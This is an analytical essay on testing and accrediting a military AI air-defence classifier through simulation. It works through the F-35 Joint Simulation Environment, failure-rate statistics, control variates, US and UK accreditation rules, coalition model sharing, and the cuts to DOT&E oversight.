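According to the Air Force Test Center, British and Australian staff held key leadership positions in the F-35 trials, and an Australian wing commander led the work on the Joint Simulation Environment (JSE). Several allies also fly the F-35, so evaluators can learn something about those allies' aircraft from a simulated one.

It is much less clear whether other allied aircraft took part, even as models. In the test design for the combined attack missions, DOT&E lists the factors that testers deliberately varied, including the F-35 variant, the time of day and the range of the enemy's missiles. Another factor is friendly support, which is either EA-18 Growlers, jamming aircraft flown by the US Navy, or none. DOT&E's 2023 report mentions deficiencies in friendly models but doesn't name the aircraft.

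The trials therefore set no clear precedent for the air-defence unit's problem. They were meant to find out how well the F-35 could fight, and a scenario can test that without including any allied helicopters that the F-35 might mistake for an enemy. Allied staff in the control room can point out that such a helicopter is missing, but they can't supply its signature.

### Keeping the accreditation current

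The accreditation covered only one configuration of the F-35. The Marine Corps and other services were already flying newer software versions by 2023, but DOT&E notes that the JSE was neither configured nor accredited to test them. Testers evaluated two later versions only in open-air trials.

Each new version of the aircraft's software needs a matching version of F-35 In-A-Box. DOT&E reported in 2023 that licensing issues with this model had helped delay the JSE's modernisation. Owning the simulator evidently did not protect the government from such delays, because it still depended on the manufacturer for the most important component.

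In 2024, DOT&E expected the next accreditation during fiscal 2026. A year later, DOT&E's *F-35 Lightning II* put it in early fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026. Even on that schedule, it would come more than three years after the previous accreditation. DOT&E also called it "unacceptable" that the programme had contracted for only one F-35 model after a release due the following year. The programme office plans to order more as its modernisation plan matures.

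The JSE is expanding. A joint Air Force and Navy organisation now manages the environment and its threat models, and the Air Force is setting up sites at Edwards Air Force Base in California and Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada. The plan for Nellis was up to 12 F-35 cockpits and four F-22 cockpits by the end of 2025. These would allow more trials, but the F-35 cockpits were planned in the configuration from the 2023 trials, so they would still simulate an older version of the aircraft.

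Damage and repairs can make a real stealth aircraft easier to detect, so the test plan requires the armed services to keep measuring the radar signatures of two flying F-35s of each variant. According to DOT&E, nobody had done so since the original evaluation. The measurements would also help to show whether the simulated F-35 is still as hard to detect as one that has spent years in service.

A learned classifier could make this problem worse. If its developers retrained it every three months, they would produce 12 versions in the three years between two such accreditations, and each version would need new evidence.

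### Fidelity for a particular use

A simulation's fidelity matters only in the features that affect the answer to the question, so the common practice of rating a whole simulation as high or low in fidelity is too coarse. If engineers spent a year adding visual detail to the forest under a helicopter, the air-defence classifier would give the same labels, because it has no camera.

A crude IFF model, by contrast, could ruin the result. Suppose the simulation assumes that every friendly helicopter with working equipment sends a valid reply, while in reality 5% of approaches produce none, perhaps because the helicopter's body blocks the antenna. Suppose also that the classifier calls 0.2% of friendly helicopters hostile when it has a reply and 20% when it doesn't. (All these rates are invented.) The simulation would give an error rate of 0.2%, but the real rate would be

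0.95 × 0.2% + 0.05 × 20% = 1.19%,

which exceeds the unit's limit of 1%. The software would pass comfortably in the simulation and fail in the field. Correcting the IFF model might take a programmer an afternoon, if anyone had measured how often replies fail.

In a different test, an operator might have to confirm each target through a camera. Testers would then need realistic trees and haze, but could perhaps use a simpler radar model. This is one reason an accreditation names an intended use. Realistic scenery alone is weak evidence that a simulation suits a test.

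The F-35 programme had several test facilities with different strengths. Lockheed Martin's laboratories could run the aircraft's software, but in 2021 DOT&E judged that they could not reproduce realistic flight conditions or the density and complexity of real targets. For a cybersecurity test of the F-35's IFF, testers put a real aircraft in a chamber whose walls absorb radio waves. The chamber could not have been used to test how eight F-35s would fight through air defences, and a simulator built for that purpose might contain no real IFF radio to attack.

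Besides taking engineers' time, added detail usually makes each run slower, and every added component needs its own data and validation. Before paying for a detailed model, testers can run the same scenarios with a crude and a moderately detailed version of one component and count how often the labels differ. If they almost never do, the money is better spent elsewhere, though this check cannot detect effects that both versions omit.

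### Four ways to make a run

Programmes can choose among fast, simple simulations, detailed simulations, hardware in the loop and live trials. The examples below come from different kinds of test, so they show orders of magnitude rather than exact prices.

| Method | Speed | What uses up the budget | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, simple simulation | Camus and colleagues computed about 50 radar images a second on one graphics card | Building a model of each platform | Any physics that the model leaves out |
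| Detailed simulation with real pilots (the JSE) | 64 trials in at most three weeks | Eight years of development and validation | Shared errors in the models, and newer software versions |
| Hardware in the loop | Real time: 2,000 ten-minute engagements take one set of equipment two weeks | Scarce equipment and laboratory time | Anything missing from the signals that testers feed in |
| Live trials (the F-35 attack missions) | 20 valid trials in about eight months | 149 F-35 flights, plus the opposing aircraft | Weapons that the range lacks, and conditions too dangerous to stage |

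Methods with a low cost per run move the expense to an earlier stage. An extra run in the JSE costs little compared with the eight years of work before the first one, whereas every extra live trial needs aircraft, crews, fuel and spare parts. DOT&E estimates that the F-35 programme must fund 12 test aircraft to have eight available for most missions. A simulator therefore makes most sense when many tests can share it, and a programme that needs only 20 trials of something it can safely fly may do better without one.

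### What a perfect score can prove

Suppose the software has the same probability p of failing in every run, and the runs are independent. The chance that it gets through n runs without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. If testers see no failures, they can reject, with 95% confidence, any value of p that would make this chance smaller than 5%. The highest failure rate still consistent with the result is therefore

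p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Independent runs, no failures | Upper bound on the failure rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 64 | 4.6% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |
| 29,956 | 0.01% |

If no run fails, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is roughly three divided by the number of runs. Lowering the bound tenfold therefore takes about ten times as many runs. One failure in 64 runs raises the bound from 4.6% to 7.2%.

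The 4.6% figure doesn't apply to the F-35, because its 64 trials were a different kind of test. The testers deliberately varied the missions and conditions, so the chance of success differed from one trial to the next, and the pilots could learn during the trials. The evaluators also wanted to know how lethal and survivable the F-35 was in different circumstances, which takes more than counting passes and failures. Evaluators can answer such questions well with a designed experiment of 64 trials, but they can't use it to show that something happens less than once in a thousand missions.

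The air-defence unit might need a bound of 0.1% on some dangerous error, such as firing after the operator has cancelled. With ten-minute engagements, one set of hardware in the loop could complete the required 2,995 runs in about three weeks. The same number would take about 2.7 years at the pace of the JSE trials and about 104 years at the pace of the F-35's live attack missions. (The F-35 team flew other tests in the same months, so the last figure somewhat overstates the time live trials would need.) Testers can therefore demonstrate a very low failure rate only in simulation or after long service.

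Even 2,995 runs would be a harsh test for the manufacturer. If the software's true failure rate were 0.1%, it would have only a 5% chance of completing all the runs without a failure. To have a 90% chance of passing, it would need a true failure rate of about one in 28,000 runs. Testers can make the test less harsh by allowing one failure, but they then need about 4,740 runs to establish the same bound.

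The count also applies to each condition separately. Testing the unit's 1% limit for friendly helicopters takes 299 runs if testers allow no errors. Three helicopter types, two IFF states and four link states make 24 conditions, which require 7,176 runs in total. A fast simulation could easily complete them in one night, but at the pace of the JSE they would take more than six years.

Simulated runs can easily fail to be independent. Suppose the testers write 30 scenarios and repeat each one 100 times with different radar noise. If the classifier's errors come from the noise, they have 3,000 independent runs. But if an error depends on the approach route, and each scenario has one route, they have tested only 30 cases. A perfect score then bounds the failure rate at 9.5%, about a hundred times the bound from 3,000 independent runs.

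### Errors that more runs leave in place

All these bounds describe the failure rate in the simulation, and the real rate may differ because of the simulation's systematic error. On average, the square of the total error is

b² + s²/n,

where b is the systematic error, s² is the variance of a single result, and n is the number of runs. Only the second term shrinks as n grows.

Suppose the simulated rate of mislabelling is 0.5% and the real rate is 1.5%, so that b is one percentage point.

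| Simulated runs | Typical random error | Typical total error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.71 points | 1.22 points |
| 1,000 | 0.22 points | 1.02 points |
| 10,000 | 0.07 points | 1.00 points |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01 points | 1.00 points |

The random error falls below the systematic error after about 50 runs. From then on, most of the error comes from the simulation itself, and the last 990,000 runs in the table reduce the total error by almost nothing. A tester with money to spare should spend it on improving or checking the simulation.

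More runs may even mislead officials. After 100 runs, the 95% confidence interval is so wide that it will often include the true rate of 1.5%. After 10,000, it narrows to about 0.36% to 0.64%, and an official who doesn't know about the systematic error will be more confident in the wrong answer. In the extreme case, the failure cannot occur in the simulation at all, for instance because every message that cancels an engagement arrives. Such a simulation would produce a perfect score however many times it was run, whether 2,995 or 3 million.

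Testers could subtract the systematic error b if they knew it, but a few live flights give only a rough estimate of it. Many simulated runs are therefore most useful where validators have already shown that this error is small compared with the margin the requirement allows.

### Combining cheap and detailed runs

Testers can combine simulations of different fidelity. If the AI system tends to do well or badly in the same scenarios in both a cheap simulation and a detailed one, testers can use many cheap runs to make a few detailed ones more informative. Statisticians call the cheap result a control variate.

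Suppose the testers want to know the average range at which the classifier first labels a helicopter correctly. They run 100 randomly chosen scenarios in both simulations. The average is 31 kilometres in the detailed simulation and 36 in the simpler one. They then make 100,000 more runs in the simpler simulation, which average 34 kilometres, two less than in the first 100 scenarios. Those first scenarios were therefore probably a little easier than usual, and 31 kilometres is probably too optimistic.

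The corrected estimate is

ȳ − β(x̄ − m),

where ȳ is the detailed average, x̄ is the cheap average in the same scenarios, and m is the cheap average over all its runs. The best value of β is ρσ_y/σ_x, where ρ is the correlation between the paired results and the two σs are their standard deviations, σ_y for the detailed simulation and σ_x for the cheap one. If these are 10 and 12 kilometres and the correlation is 0.9, β is 0.75, and the estimate becomes 31 − 0.75 × (36 − 34) = 29.5 kilometres.

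The simpler simulation was consistently five kilometres more optimistic than the detailed one, but this error cancelled out because the formula uses only the difference between two of the simpler simulation's averages. A simpler model can be useful even when its absolute values are badly wrong, as long as it correctly shows which scenarios are harder.

With unlimited cheap runs, the correction multiplies the variance of the estimate by 1 − ρ². Each detailed run is then worth 1/(1 − ρ²) ordinary ones:

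| Correlation | Value of one detailed run |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5.3 runs |
| 0.7 | 2.0 runs |
| 0.5 | 1.3 runs |
| 0.2 | 1.04 runs |

With the correction, the 100 detailed runs give an average as precise as 526 uncorrected runs would if the correlation is 0.9, but only as precise as 133 would if it is 0.5.

In practice, the cheap runs also cost something. If a detailed run costs 1,000 times as much as a cheap one and the correlation between their results is 0.9, the best mix is about 65 cheap runs for each detailed run, and the budget goes about 4.6 times as far as it would on detailed runs alone. If a detailed run costs only ten times as much, that factor drops to about 1.9. If the correlation is also only 0.5, testers would do better to spend the whole budget on detailed runs.

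High correlations are harder to achieve for rare errors than for averages. Suppose each simulation shows the classifier mislabelling 1% of friendly helicopters, and half of the detailed simulation's errors occur in scenarios where the simpler one also shows an error. The correlation between their errors is then only about 0.5. For a correlation of 0.9, about 90% of the errors would have to occur in the same scenarios. If the errors come from rotor flicker or ground echoes, which a simpler model is likely to leave out, the two sets of errors may hardly overlap.

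Testers must also measure the correlation in the conditions for which they want an estimate. The two simulations may agree closely about the nation's own helicopters with a good data link, because engineers had plenty of data for both. For an ally's helicopter on a bad link, the detailed simulation might include lost messages and an unfamiliar rotor, while the simpler one uses a generic helicopter and a fixed delay. Suppose the testers set β for a correlation of 0.9 and the true correlation for that helicopter is 0.2. If the spread of the results stays the same, the correction makes the variance 45% higher than if they had used the detailed runs alone. With that β, the correction helps only if the true correlation is above 0.45.

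Measuring the correlation takes detailed runs, which are scarce. If 20 pairs of results give a correlation of 0.9, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.76 to 0.96, so a detailed run could be worth anything from 2.4 to 13 ordinary ones. Testers who budget for the middle of that range may buy too few runs.

This method does not remove the detailed simulation's systematic error, because it only estimates what that simulation would have shown in many more runs. But testers can apply the same method with live trials in place of the detailed simulation, and the detailed simulation in place of the less detailed one. If the classifier's scores in 20 real flights correlated at 0.9 with its scores in simulations of the same flights, the combined results would estimate its average score as precisely as about 105 real flights alone. This corrects the simulation's systematic error because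 the live results determine the average level of the estimate.

This is probably the best use of a good simulation when allies can spare only a few helicopters. But it works only for the conditions from which the testers drew the flights, so it doesn't apply at 30 metres if every flight stayed above 150 metres.

### Digital twins in current programmes

A digital twin is a computer model of a particular system that engineers update with data from the real one. The Pentagon's modernisation plans rely heavily on such models to make testing faster. The Army's test command already models its vehicle ranges digitally, and its officials told GAO that they can run far more repetitions than on a real range and simulate weather that is not present on the day of a test.

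GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) covers eight weapons programmes in the Army, Navy and Air Force. The auditors reviewed acquisition strategies and test plans and found none in which officials had considered using digital twins to support repeated cycles of development and testing. Officials in nearly half of the programmes said they had not asked testers for advice when they drew up their acquisition strategy.

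The strategy shapes the contract, which determines whether testers get the manufacturer's model. Air Force testers told GAO that obtaining models and data had sometimes taken an extra year of negotiations. The F-35's licensing trouble was therefore not unique to that very large programme. For the air-defence software, the government should require the program, its interfaces and the right to run both in a government simulator before it chooses a supplier, while competing companies still have a reason to agree.

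The Defense Science Board found that cost keeps some programmes from using digital tools. Testers usually have no budget for such tools and depend on the programmes whose products they test. A small programme may be unable to afford a simulation that would pay for itself if ten programmes shared it. The Pentagon has a central fund for test facilities, but it pays only for projects that meet the needs of more than one service.

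Nobody has shown how much digital twins would save. The Department of Defense asked GAO to estimate the costs and savings of GAO's recommendations, and GAO replied that the Department should weigh the costs itself. GAO bases its case mainly on how leading companies bring products to market quickly. Those companies can learn from customers after a product goes on sale, whereas an air-defence unit may first meet a particular attacker in war. The practices GAO checked for concern speed, early involvement of testers and feedback from users, so a programme could adopt all of them without anyone comparing its digital twin with live data.

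The F-35 programme planned to rely more on simulation and less on flight tests when developing the aircraft's later software. But DOT&E found that the programme made no significant additions to its simulation facilities, and engineers ended up flying each version, fixing it and flying it again. In 2025, GAO still recommended that the programme make more use of digital models. Simulation may save money, but a programme that cuts flight tests before it has paid for the simulator won't get the evidence it needs from either.

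The Department agreed fully with seven of GAO's 13 recommendations and partly with five. The Navy rejected the remaining one, on agreements with users, and said it would wait for new Department-wide policy before changing its own rules on digital models. In November 2025 the Secretary of Defense ordered the Department to modernise its test facilities and reduce test oversight, months after ordering staff cuts at DOT&E. More programmes may therefore ask to rely on simulation while fewer people are available to review those requests.

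Models are likely to be even harder to obtain for coalition testing. If the Pentagon sometimes needs an extra year to negotiate with a company it pays, an ally's helicopter manufacturer, which may have no contract with the Pentagon, has even less reason to hand over a detailed model.

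## Who may accredit, and whether allies accept the result

The argument's sixth premise is that both a competent authority and the allies who will operate beside the software accept the result. An ally can lend its helicopter model to another country's testers without agreeing to trust their results. In the running example, four governments must accept the result, and three of them did not run the tests.

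### Why accreditation is national

Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires a state that develops, buys or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. The protocol binds Britain. The United States has not ratified it but reviews its weapons under its own policy. A state bound by Article 36 must still review a weapon it buys from an ally, so two states can review the same weapon and reach different answers.

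These legal reviews are mostly about civilians. Lawyers reviewing the air-defence software would worry more about it labelling an airliner hostile than about it labelling a friendly helicopter hostile, so a simulation accredited for the helicopter case would be of little use to them.

The rules for simulations are national as well. In the United States, the Department of Defense leaves accreditation to its operational test agencies and, for live-fire tests, to the organisations that run them. If someone has already validated a simulation, the Americans must still check whether that work followed their procedures and suits the new use. The manual makes no exception for allies, so a British validation report could save an American agency a lot of work, but the agency would still have to decide for itself whether to accredit the simulation.

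The British rules, set out in the Ministry of Defence's *JSP 939 Defence Policy for Modelling & Simulation (M&S)* (2023), aim mainly at value for money instead, by making models reusable across the armed forces and compatible with those of allies. Each service appoints a technical authority, who treats a simulation as non-compliant until someone shows otherwise. Only these officials can find a simulation compliant, and the head of technical authority at the Defence Modelling and Simulation Office then endorses the finding. The ministry's *The Defence Modelling & Simulation (M&S) Office (DMSO) Blueprint* describes a senior board that enforces the policy. The ministry updated the policy in January 2025, according to its public page, *Defence policy for modelling and simulation (JSP 939)* (2018).

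| | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for simulation | Manual 5000.102 | JSP 939 |
| Who decides | The service's operational test agency | The service's technical authority, with endorsement from the modelling office |
| Main question | Are the results close enough to reality for one stated use? | Does the simulation fit with other defence models, data and standards? |
| Further check | DOT&E, for programmes under its oversight | A senior board, for disputes that officials can't settle |
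| Rules for AI | Manual 5000.101 | JSP 936 |

A simulation could therefore comply with JSP 939 and still be too inaccurate to answer the helicopter question. An American agency could also accredit a simulator that does not connect to any system in Britain.

When a British programme develops a digital model of its own equipment during procurement, it must give the model to the Defence Simulation Centre for use across the armed forces. Allies don't automatically get access, but the government has a model it could share. This rule would have helped the F-35 programme, which had trouble licensing the manufacturer's aircraft model.

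The Ministry of Defence issued a separate directive for AI, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936, which it calls the principal framework for adopting AI safely and responsibly. AGORA's *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence (UK MoD)*, an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, lists safety, security, assurance, and compliance with national and international law among the directive's subjects. The directive is evidently difficult to put into practice, since Cockburn and Farrow's *AI Assurance in UK Defence* (2026) is a whole report on the problems of doing so.

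American and British simulation rules do not require either country to accept an ally's accreditation. The American manual lists no international agreement among its references, and only British officials can rule that a simulation complies with JSP 939. Governments could create such an obligation by treaty, but a general one would make little sense because each accreditation is for one stated use. An accreditation based on one country's helicopters and flying heights would not cover an ally flying different helicopters at different heights.

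Military airworthiness is a more workable precedent. Some national authorities examine how their counterparts operate and then recognise parts of each other's work, so they do not have to repeat every inspection.

Nations find it easier to agree on technical standards. JSP 939 directs the British modelling office to work with NATO's Modelling and Simulation Group and with international standards bodies. Engineers have long had standards for linking simulators, such as the High Level Architecture, which specifies how separate simulations exchange data while they run. A common standard lets a British simulator read the position of a simulated American helicopter, but it does not ensure that the position is correct.

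### Joint simulation with private models

Countries that won't share their models can still run them together. In a federation, each nation keeps its model on its own computers, and the simulators exchange only outputs. For the helicopter question, the unit's simulator would send the ally's computer the radar's position and the details of its pulse. The ally's computer would calculate the echo from the secret signature and send back only the echo for the classifier to label, so the unit's testers would never see the signature.

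This protects the signature less than it seems. If the radar sweeps past the helicopter every four seconds, a ten-minute engagement produces 150 echoes, and 2,000 engagements produce 300,000. A map of the signature in half-degree steps all the way round, at 60 elevations, has only 720 × 60 = 43,200 points. The simulated flights wouldn't cover every angle, but anyone who kept the echoes could reconstruct much of the map for that radar's frequencies.

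The ally can reveal less by running a sealed copy of the classifier with its own signature model and returning only the total number of wrong labels. A total of 90 in 2,000 runs reveals almost nothing about the helicopter, and it is the figure the certifying official needs. But engineers couldn't tell from the total whether the errors came from the rotor, the viewing angle or a fault in the ally's model. The ally would also have a copy of the classifier, which may be as secret as the helicopter's signature.

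Distance also makes it harder to link simulators in different countries. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second, so a message from London to Adelaide, some 16,000 kilometres away, takes at least 80 milliseconds. A jet flying at 250 metres per second covers 40 metres during the round trip. Simulators can correct the jet's position for that delay, but they can't exchange radar pulses one at a time when the pulses are less than a millisecond apart. The ally would have to calculate its echoes in advance or send its model to the test site in a sealed computer.

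Validating a hidden model is harder still, because an ally is likely to withhold the assumptions and live data that American accreditation reports must include. In turn, the Department of Defense manual requires American officials to protect any report that reveals a weakness an enemy could exploit, and those weaknesses may include the ones an ally most needs to know about.

Testers can partly get around this by comparing the model's echoes with those from real flights, which shows how well the model agrees with reality on those flights without requiring access to its contents. For conditions that nobody flew, such as 30 metres above a forest, they would have to rely on the ally's word, because judging the model on physical grounds requires knowing what is in it.

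### Validating models in combination

Even if each nation's model is good, the models may give a wrong result when combined. When a programme joins several accredited models, the Department of Defense requires its working group to verify and validate the connections as well, and to confirm that the models' differing assumptions don't together produce a wrong result. The group works from mission threads, which describe step by step how the combined systems and their operators respond to events.

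A joint simulation can mislead if a single message means different things in two of its components. Suppose an ally's helicopter answers 80% of IFF challenges, and the ally's model reproduces this correctly. In the air-defence software, "no reply" means three unanswered challenges in a row, but the joint simulation sends it after one. If each challenge is independent, one goes unanswered 20% of the time and three in a row only 0.8% of the time.

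With the error rates from the earlier IFF example, 0.2% with a reply and 20% without, the real rate of hostile labels would be

0.992 × 0.2% + 0.008 × 20% ≈ 0.36%,

while the joint simulation would show

0.8 × 0.2% + 0.2 × 20% ≈ 4.2%.

The software would fail its 1% limit because of an error that exists only in the connection, although both nations had validated their own models. The opposite mismatch would let unsafe software pass.

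The programme manager must also make working agreements with the owners of outside models and plan how to control their versions. This takes a lot of work in a coalition. If four nations each update their models twice a year, the combination can change eight times a year, and each change could introduce a new mismatch. The partners would have to agree on a set of versions and freeze it during the runs for record.

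The manual doesn't say what to do if an owner won't reveal its assumptions. The working group could still catch the IFF mismatch by sending test messages through the whole chain and checking the result against a real interrogator. It would be less likely to notice that both nations had left ground echoes out of their models, each thinking the other had included them.

NATO and individual nations hold interoperability exercises, which can expose faults in the connections between their systems. Participants can check, for instance, that an identity sent by one nation's system appears correctly on another's screen. But the first system may have sent the wrong identity, and a successful exercise does not show how often that happens.

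In a 2023 trial, the AUKUS partners exchanged AI models. This lets a recipient test an ally's model on its own data instead of relying on the owner's figures. However, the exchange did not certify the models for use by the other partners. An ally with a different radar, for instance, would need new tests of the air-defence unit's classifier. The later AUKUS trial of ground vehicles under electronic attack didn't produce a shared certificate either.

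### Fewer people to check the evidence

An ally would want to know who had checked an American result before relying on it. For many large programmes, that has been the Pentagon's Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E). Congress created the office in 1983 after scandals over poorly tested weapons, including the Sergeant York air-defence gun.

In a memo dated 27 May 2025, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (Department of Defense, 2025), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office to 30 civilian and 15 military posts and ended its contractor support within a week. He wrote that an internal review had found redundant and non-essential functions that slowed the delivery of weapons. He expected the cuts to save more than $300 million a year.

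Reports differ on the size of the cut because they start from different totals. The office had 126 authorised civilian posts, 106 of them filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). Going from 126 to 30 is a cut of 76%. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) counted 94 people at work, including military staff, which makes the cut just over half.

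GAO reviewed the effects in June 2026. By January, the office had recovered to 45 authorised civilian posts, but the recovery was uneven:

| Area | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |

The list of programmes under DOT&E's oversight also shrank, from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025, but the number of programmes per authorised civilian post still rose from about two to nearly four. The list shrank partly for reasons other than the cuts. Military Times (2026) reports that some programmes had finished testing, others had merged or ended, and DOT&E decided that some no longer needed oversight.

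The office's action officers, who assess individual programmes, told GAO that they now had more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both. They said this made it more likely that weapons would reach troops with undocumented shortcomings. GAO presented this as the officers' view, though some press reports attributed it to GAO. Action officers have an interest in keeping their colleagues' jobs, but they also know the work better than anyone else. GAO did not identify a weapon that had reached troops with a fault the office had missed.

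The gaps in expertise included electronic warfare, which matters when allies want assurance about software that has to work through jamming. The Institute for Defense Analyses manages the live test data that validators compare simulations with, and the officers lost access to it for about two months because the institute's support contract had stopped.

Some programmes may now avoid DOT&E oversight. In February 2026, the office oversaw only 15 of about 110 efforts on the middle tier of acquisition, a faster route for developing and fielding weapons. Action officers feared that the services might use this route to avoid operational and live-fire tests. GAO made no formal recommendations but asked Congress to consider whether the law should explicitly require DOT&E to oversee these programmes.

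Warren and Norcross (2026), two Democrats on the congressional armed services committees, urged Hegseth to reverse the cuts and asked for the analysis behind them. They pointed out that Congress had since required him to request enough money for the office to do its job. The Pentagon argues that duplicated oversight delays weapons that troops need. That may be true of some of the work, but a saving of $300 million is small compared with the cost of repairing a major weapon once it is in mass production, and the memo gives no breakdown of the saving or the redundant functions.

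Foreign officials can also learn less from public sources than before. The Straits Times' *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (2026) reports that on 30 July 2026 DOT&E's director, Amy Henninger, restricted access to 25 years of unclassified annual reports. Readers now need a Defense Department access card. The department said enemies could use AI to combine scattered details into profiles of American weaknesses. That risk is real, and a list of a simulator's faults might well help an enemy. But Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) notes that the law requires DOT&E to publish the reports online. An allied government could request the reports through official channels, but its legislators and independent experts would have trouble checking what they were told.

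### The power to waive test requirements

In January 2026, Hegseth issued an AI strategy for the Department of War, the administration's name for the Department of Defense, that gave officials a new way to waive testing rules. The strategy lists test, evaluation and certification among the possible "blockers" to rapid fielding (Department of War, 2026). A monthly Barrier Removal Board, set up by the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, may waive any requirement not set by statute.

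Federal law requires operational testing before a major weapon programme goes into full-rate production, and the board can't waive that requirement. But the detailed rules on accreditation come from the Department's own manuals. Under the strategy's wording, the board could apparently let the air-defence programme skip the independent test dataset or make its runs for record in an unaccredited simulation. The memo doesn't mention simulation accreditation specifically, and the board's power to grant a waiver isn't evidence that it has granted one.

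DOT&E already had its own waiver power, so the difference is who decides. The board's job is to remove delays, while DOT&E's is to judge whether the evidence is good enough. Even an honest board official can give more weight to a current delay than to an accident that may never happen.

Hegseth argues in defence that delay is also dangerous. In a speech reported in Air University's *War Department SWAT team removes barriers to efficient AI development*, he said the Department now treated barriers, including testing, as "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences". The strategy accepts that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". A commander whose unit is under missile attack may reasonably prefer software with a 2% error rate to none at all. But he needs to know the error rate to make that choice, and he can only guess at it if the test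 that would have measured it was waived.

The strategy also calls for the latest commercial AI models to reach military users within 30 days of public release, including for work on battle management. The Department's manual on testing AI-enabled systems still excludes generative AI, so there may be no detailed test procedure to waive for those models. The British directive's cover note also urges speed, but it gives equal importance to assuring Parliament and the public that the armed forces are adopting AI safely.

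An American certificate could still be useful to an ally despite a waiver. The ally might agree that the missing test was unimportant, or run the test itself. But it can only decide between these if the certificate lists every waiver and the evidence that each waived test would have produced.

### When the developer owns the simulator

Independence matters for the simulator as well as for the office that accredits it. Shield AI, an American company that makes software to fly aircraft without a pilot, bought the simulation firm Aechelon in 2026. A developer that owns its simulator can quickly correct it with flight data and then train better software in it. But the developer may later want the government to accept results from that simulator as evidence that its software works.

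The simulator could become biased without anyone cheating. Suppose it has 40 small faults, 20 that each raise the software's score by half a percentage point and 20 that each lower it by the same amount, so the errors cancel out. The developer's engineers investigate cases where their software does unexpectedly badly, so they find and repair the 20 faults that lower the score. Each repair makes the simulator more realistic in one respect, but the score is now ten percentage points too high.

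Ownership also affects competitors. If the government adopted Shield AI's simulator for a whole class of aircraft, a rival might have to test its software in a simulator that Shield AI controlled, and could suspect that it suited Shield AI's software better. A government-run simulator can have the same problem. The F-35 simulator, for example, contained the manufacturer's model of its own aircraft.

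The U.S. Department of Defense's manual does not require a simulator's owner to be independent of the company whose product is being tested. The department does tell test agencies to seek contracts that give the government access to the simulation tools, their results and their validation reports, and the test agency still decides on accreditation.

The government could reduce the risk by keeping a frozen copy of the simulator for runs for record, so the developer can't improve its score by changing the simulator. Validators should also log whether each known fault raises or lowers the score, which would have revealed the one-sided repairs. The best check would be live flights whose data the developer has never seen. An ally has even more reason to ask for these measures, because it has no contract with the developer and can't send its own inspectors.

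### Should allies accept each other's results?

Accepting each other's results would reduce the number of test flights the four nations need. The equivalence test for the helicopter simulation takes about 60 flights, so the total would be about 240 if each nation repeated it. If they shared the results, each would fly only about 15. Each ally can also supply evidence the others can't collect, because only it can fly its own helicopters in their usual condition. Finally, a software correction could reach all four forces at once instead of waiting for four national approvals.

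The saving depends on the nations asking the same question. If sixty flights were split among four types of helicopter, each type would get only 15. The partners would first have to agree on an intended use, and they might find that they needed more flights in total than any of them had planned.

Repeating a review also has some value. If a single national review has a 30% chance of missing a serious fault, four independent reviews would all miss it 0.3⁴, or about 0.8%, of the time. Reviewers who use the same simulator would share its errors, so the real benefit is smaller. A reasonable compromise is for one nation to do the review and a second to audit it. If the two were independent, they would both miss the fault 9% of the time, at much less than four times the cost of a single review.

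Different rules of engagement are a better reason for nations to keep making their own accreditation decisions. Suppose one nation lets its operators fire on an aircraft that the software labels hostile and that gives no IFF reply, while another also requires the aircraft to behave threateningly. The same rate of wrong labels would lead to more friendly-fire deaths under the first nation's rules. The second nation could accept the measured error rate and still reject the first nation's certificate. Measurements of crew behavior would be harder to share, because training and rules affect when crews fire.

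Mutual acceptance wouldn't remove legal responsibility either. Britain and the United States investigated separately after the Patriot battery shot down the Tornado, and a government that relied on an ally's accreditation would still have to answer to its own parliament and courts. That is a good reason for its officials to read the evidence and sign for what they accept, but they don't have to repeat every simulation run.

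Hidden models are the hardest obstacle, because an official can't sign for assumptions he isn't allowed to see. Allies could partly get around this by setting their own secret tests. Each ally would run a sealed copy of the classifier on 299 independent approaches by its own helicopters and report only how many the classifier labeled hostile. That is the number of approaches needed to support the 1% limit if there are no errors. The result would hold for the conditions the ally had chosen, provided its simulation was accurate.

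Software with a true error rate of 0.1% would have about a 74% chance of passing one ally's examination but only a 41% chance of passing all three, so the nations should agree beforehand how many errors to allow. If the software still failed one ally's examination, that ally could keep its helicopters out of the unit's sector while engineers looked for the cause, and the other two could carry on.
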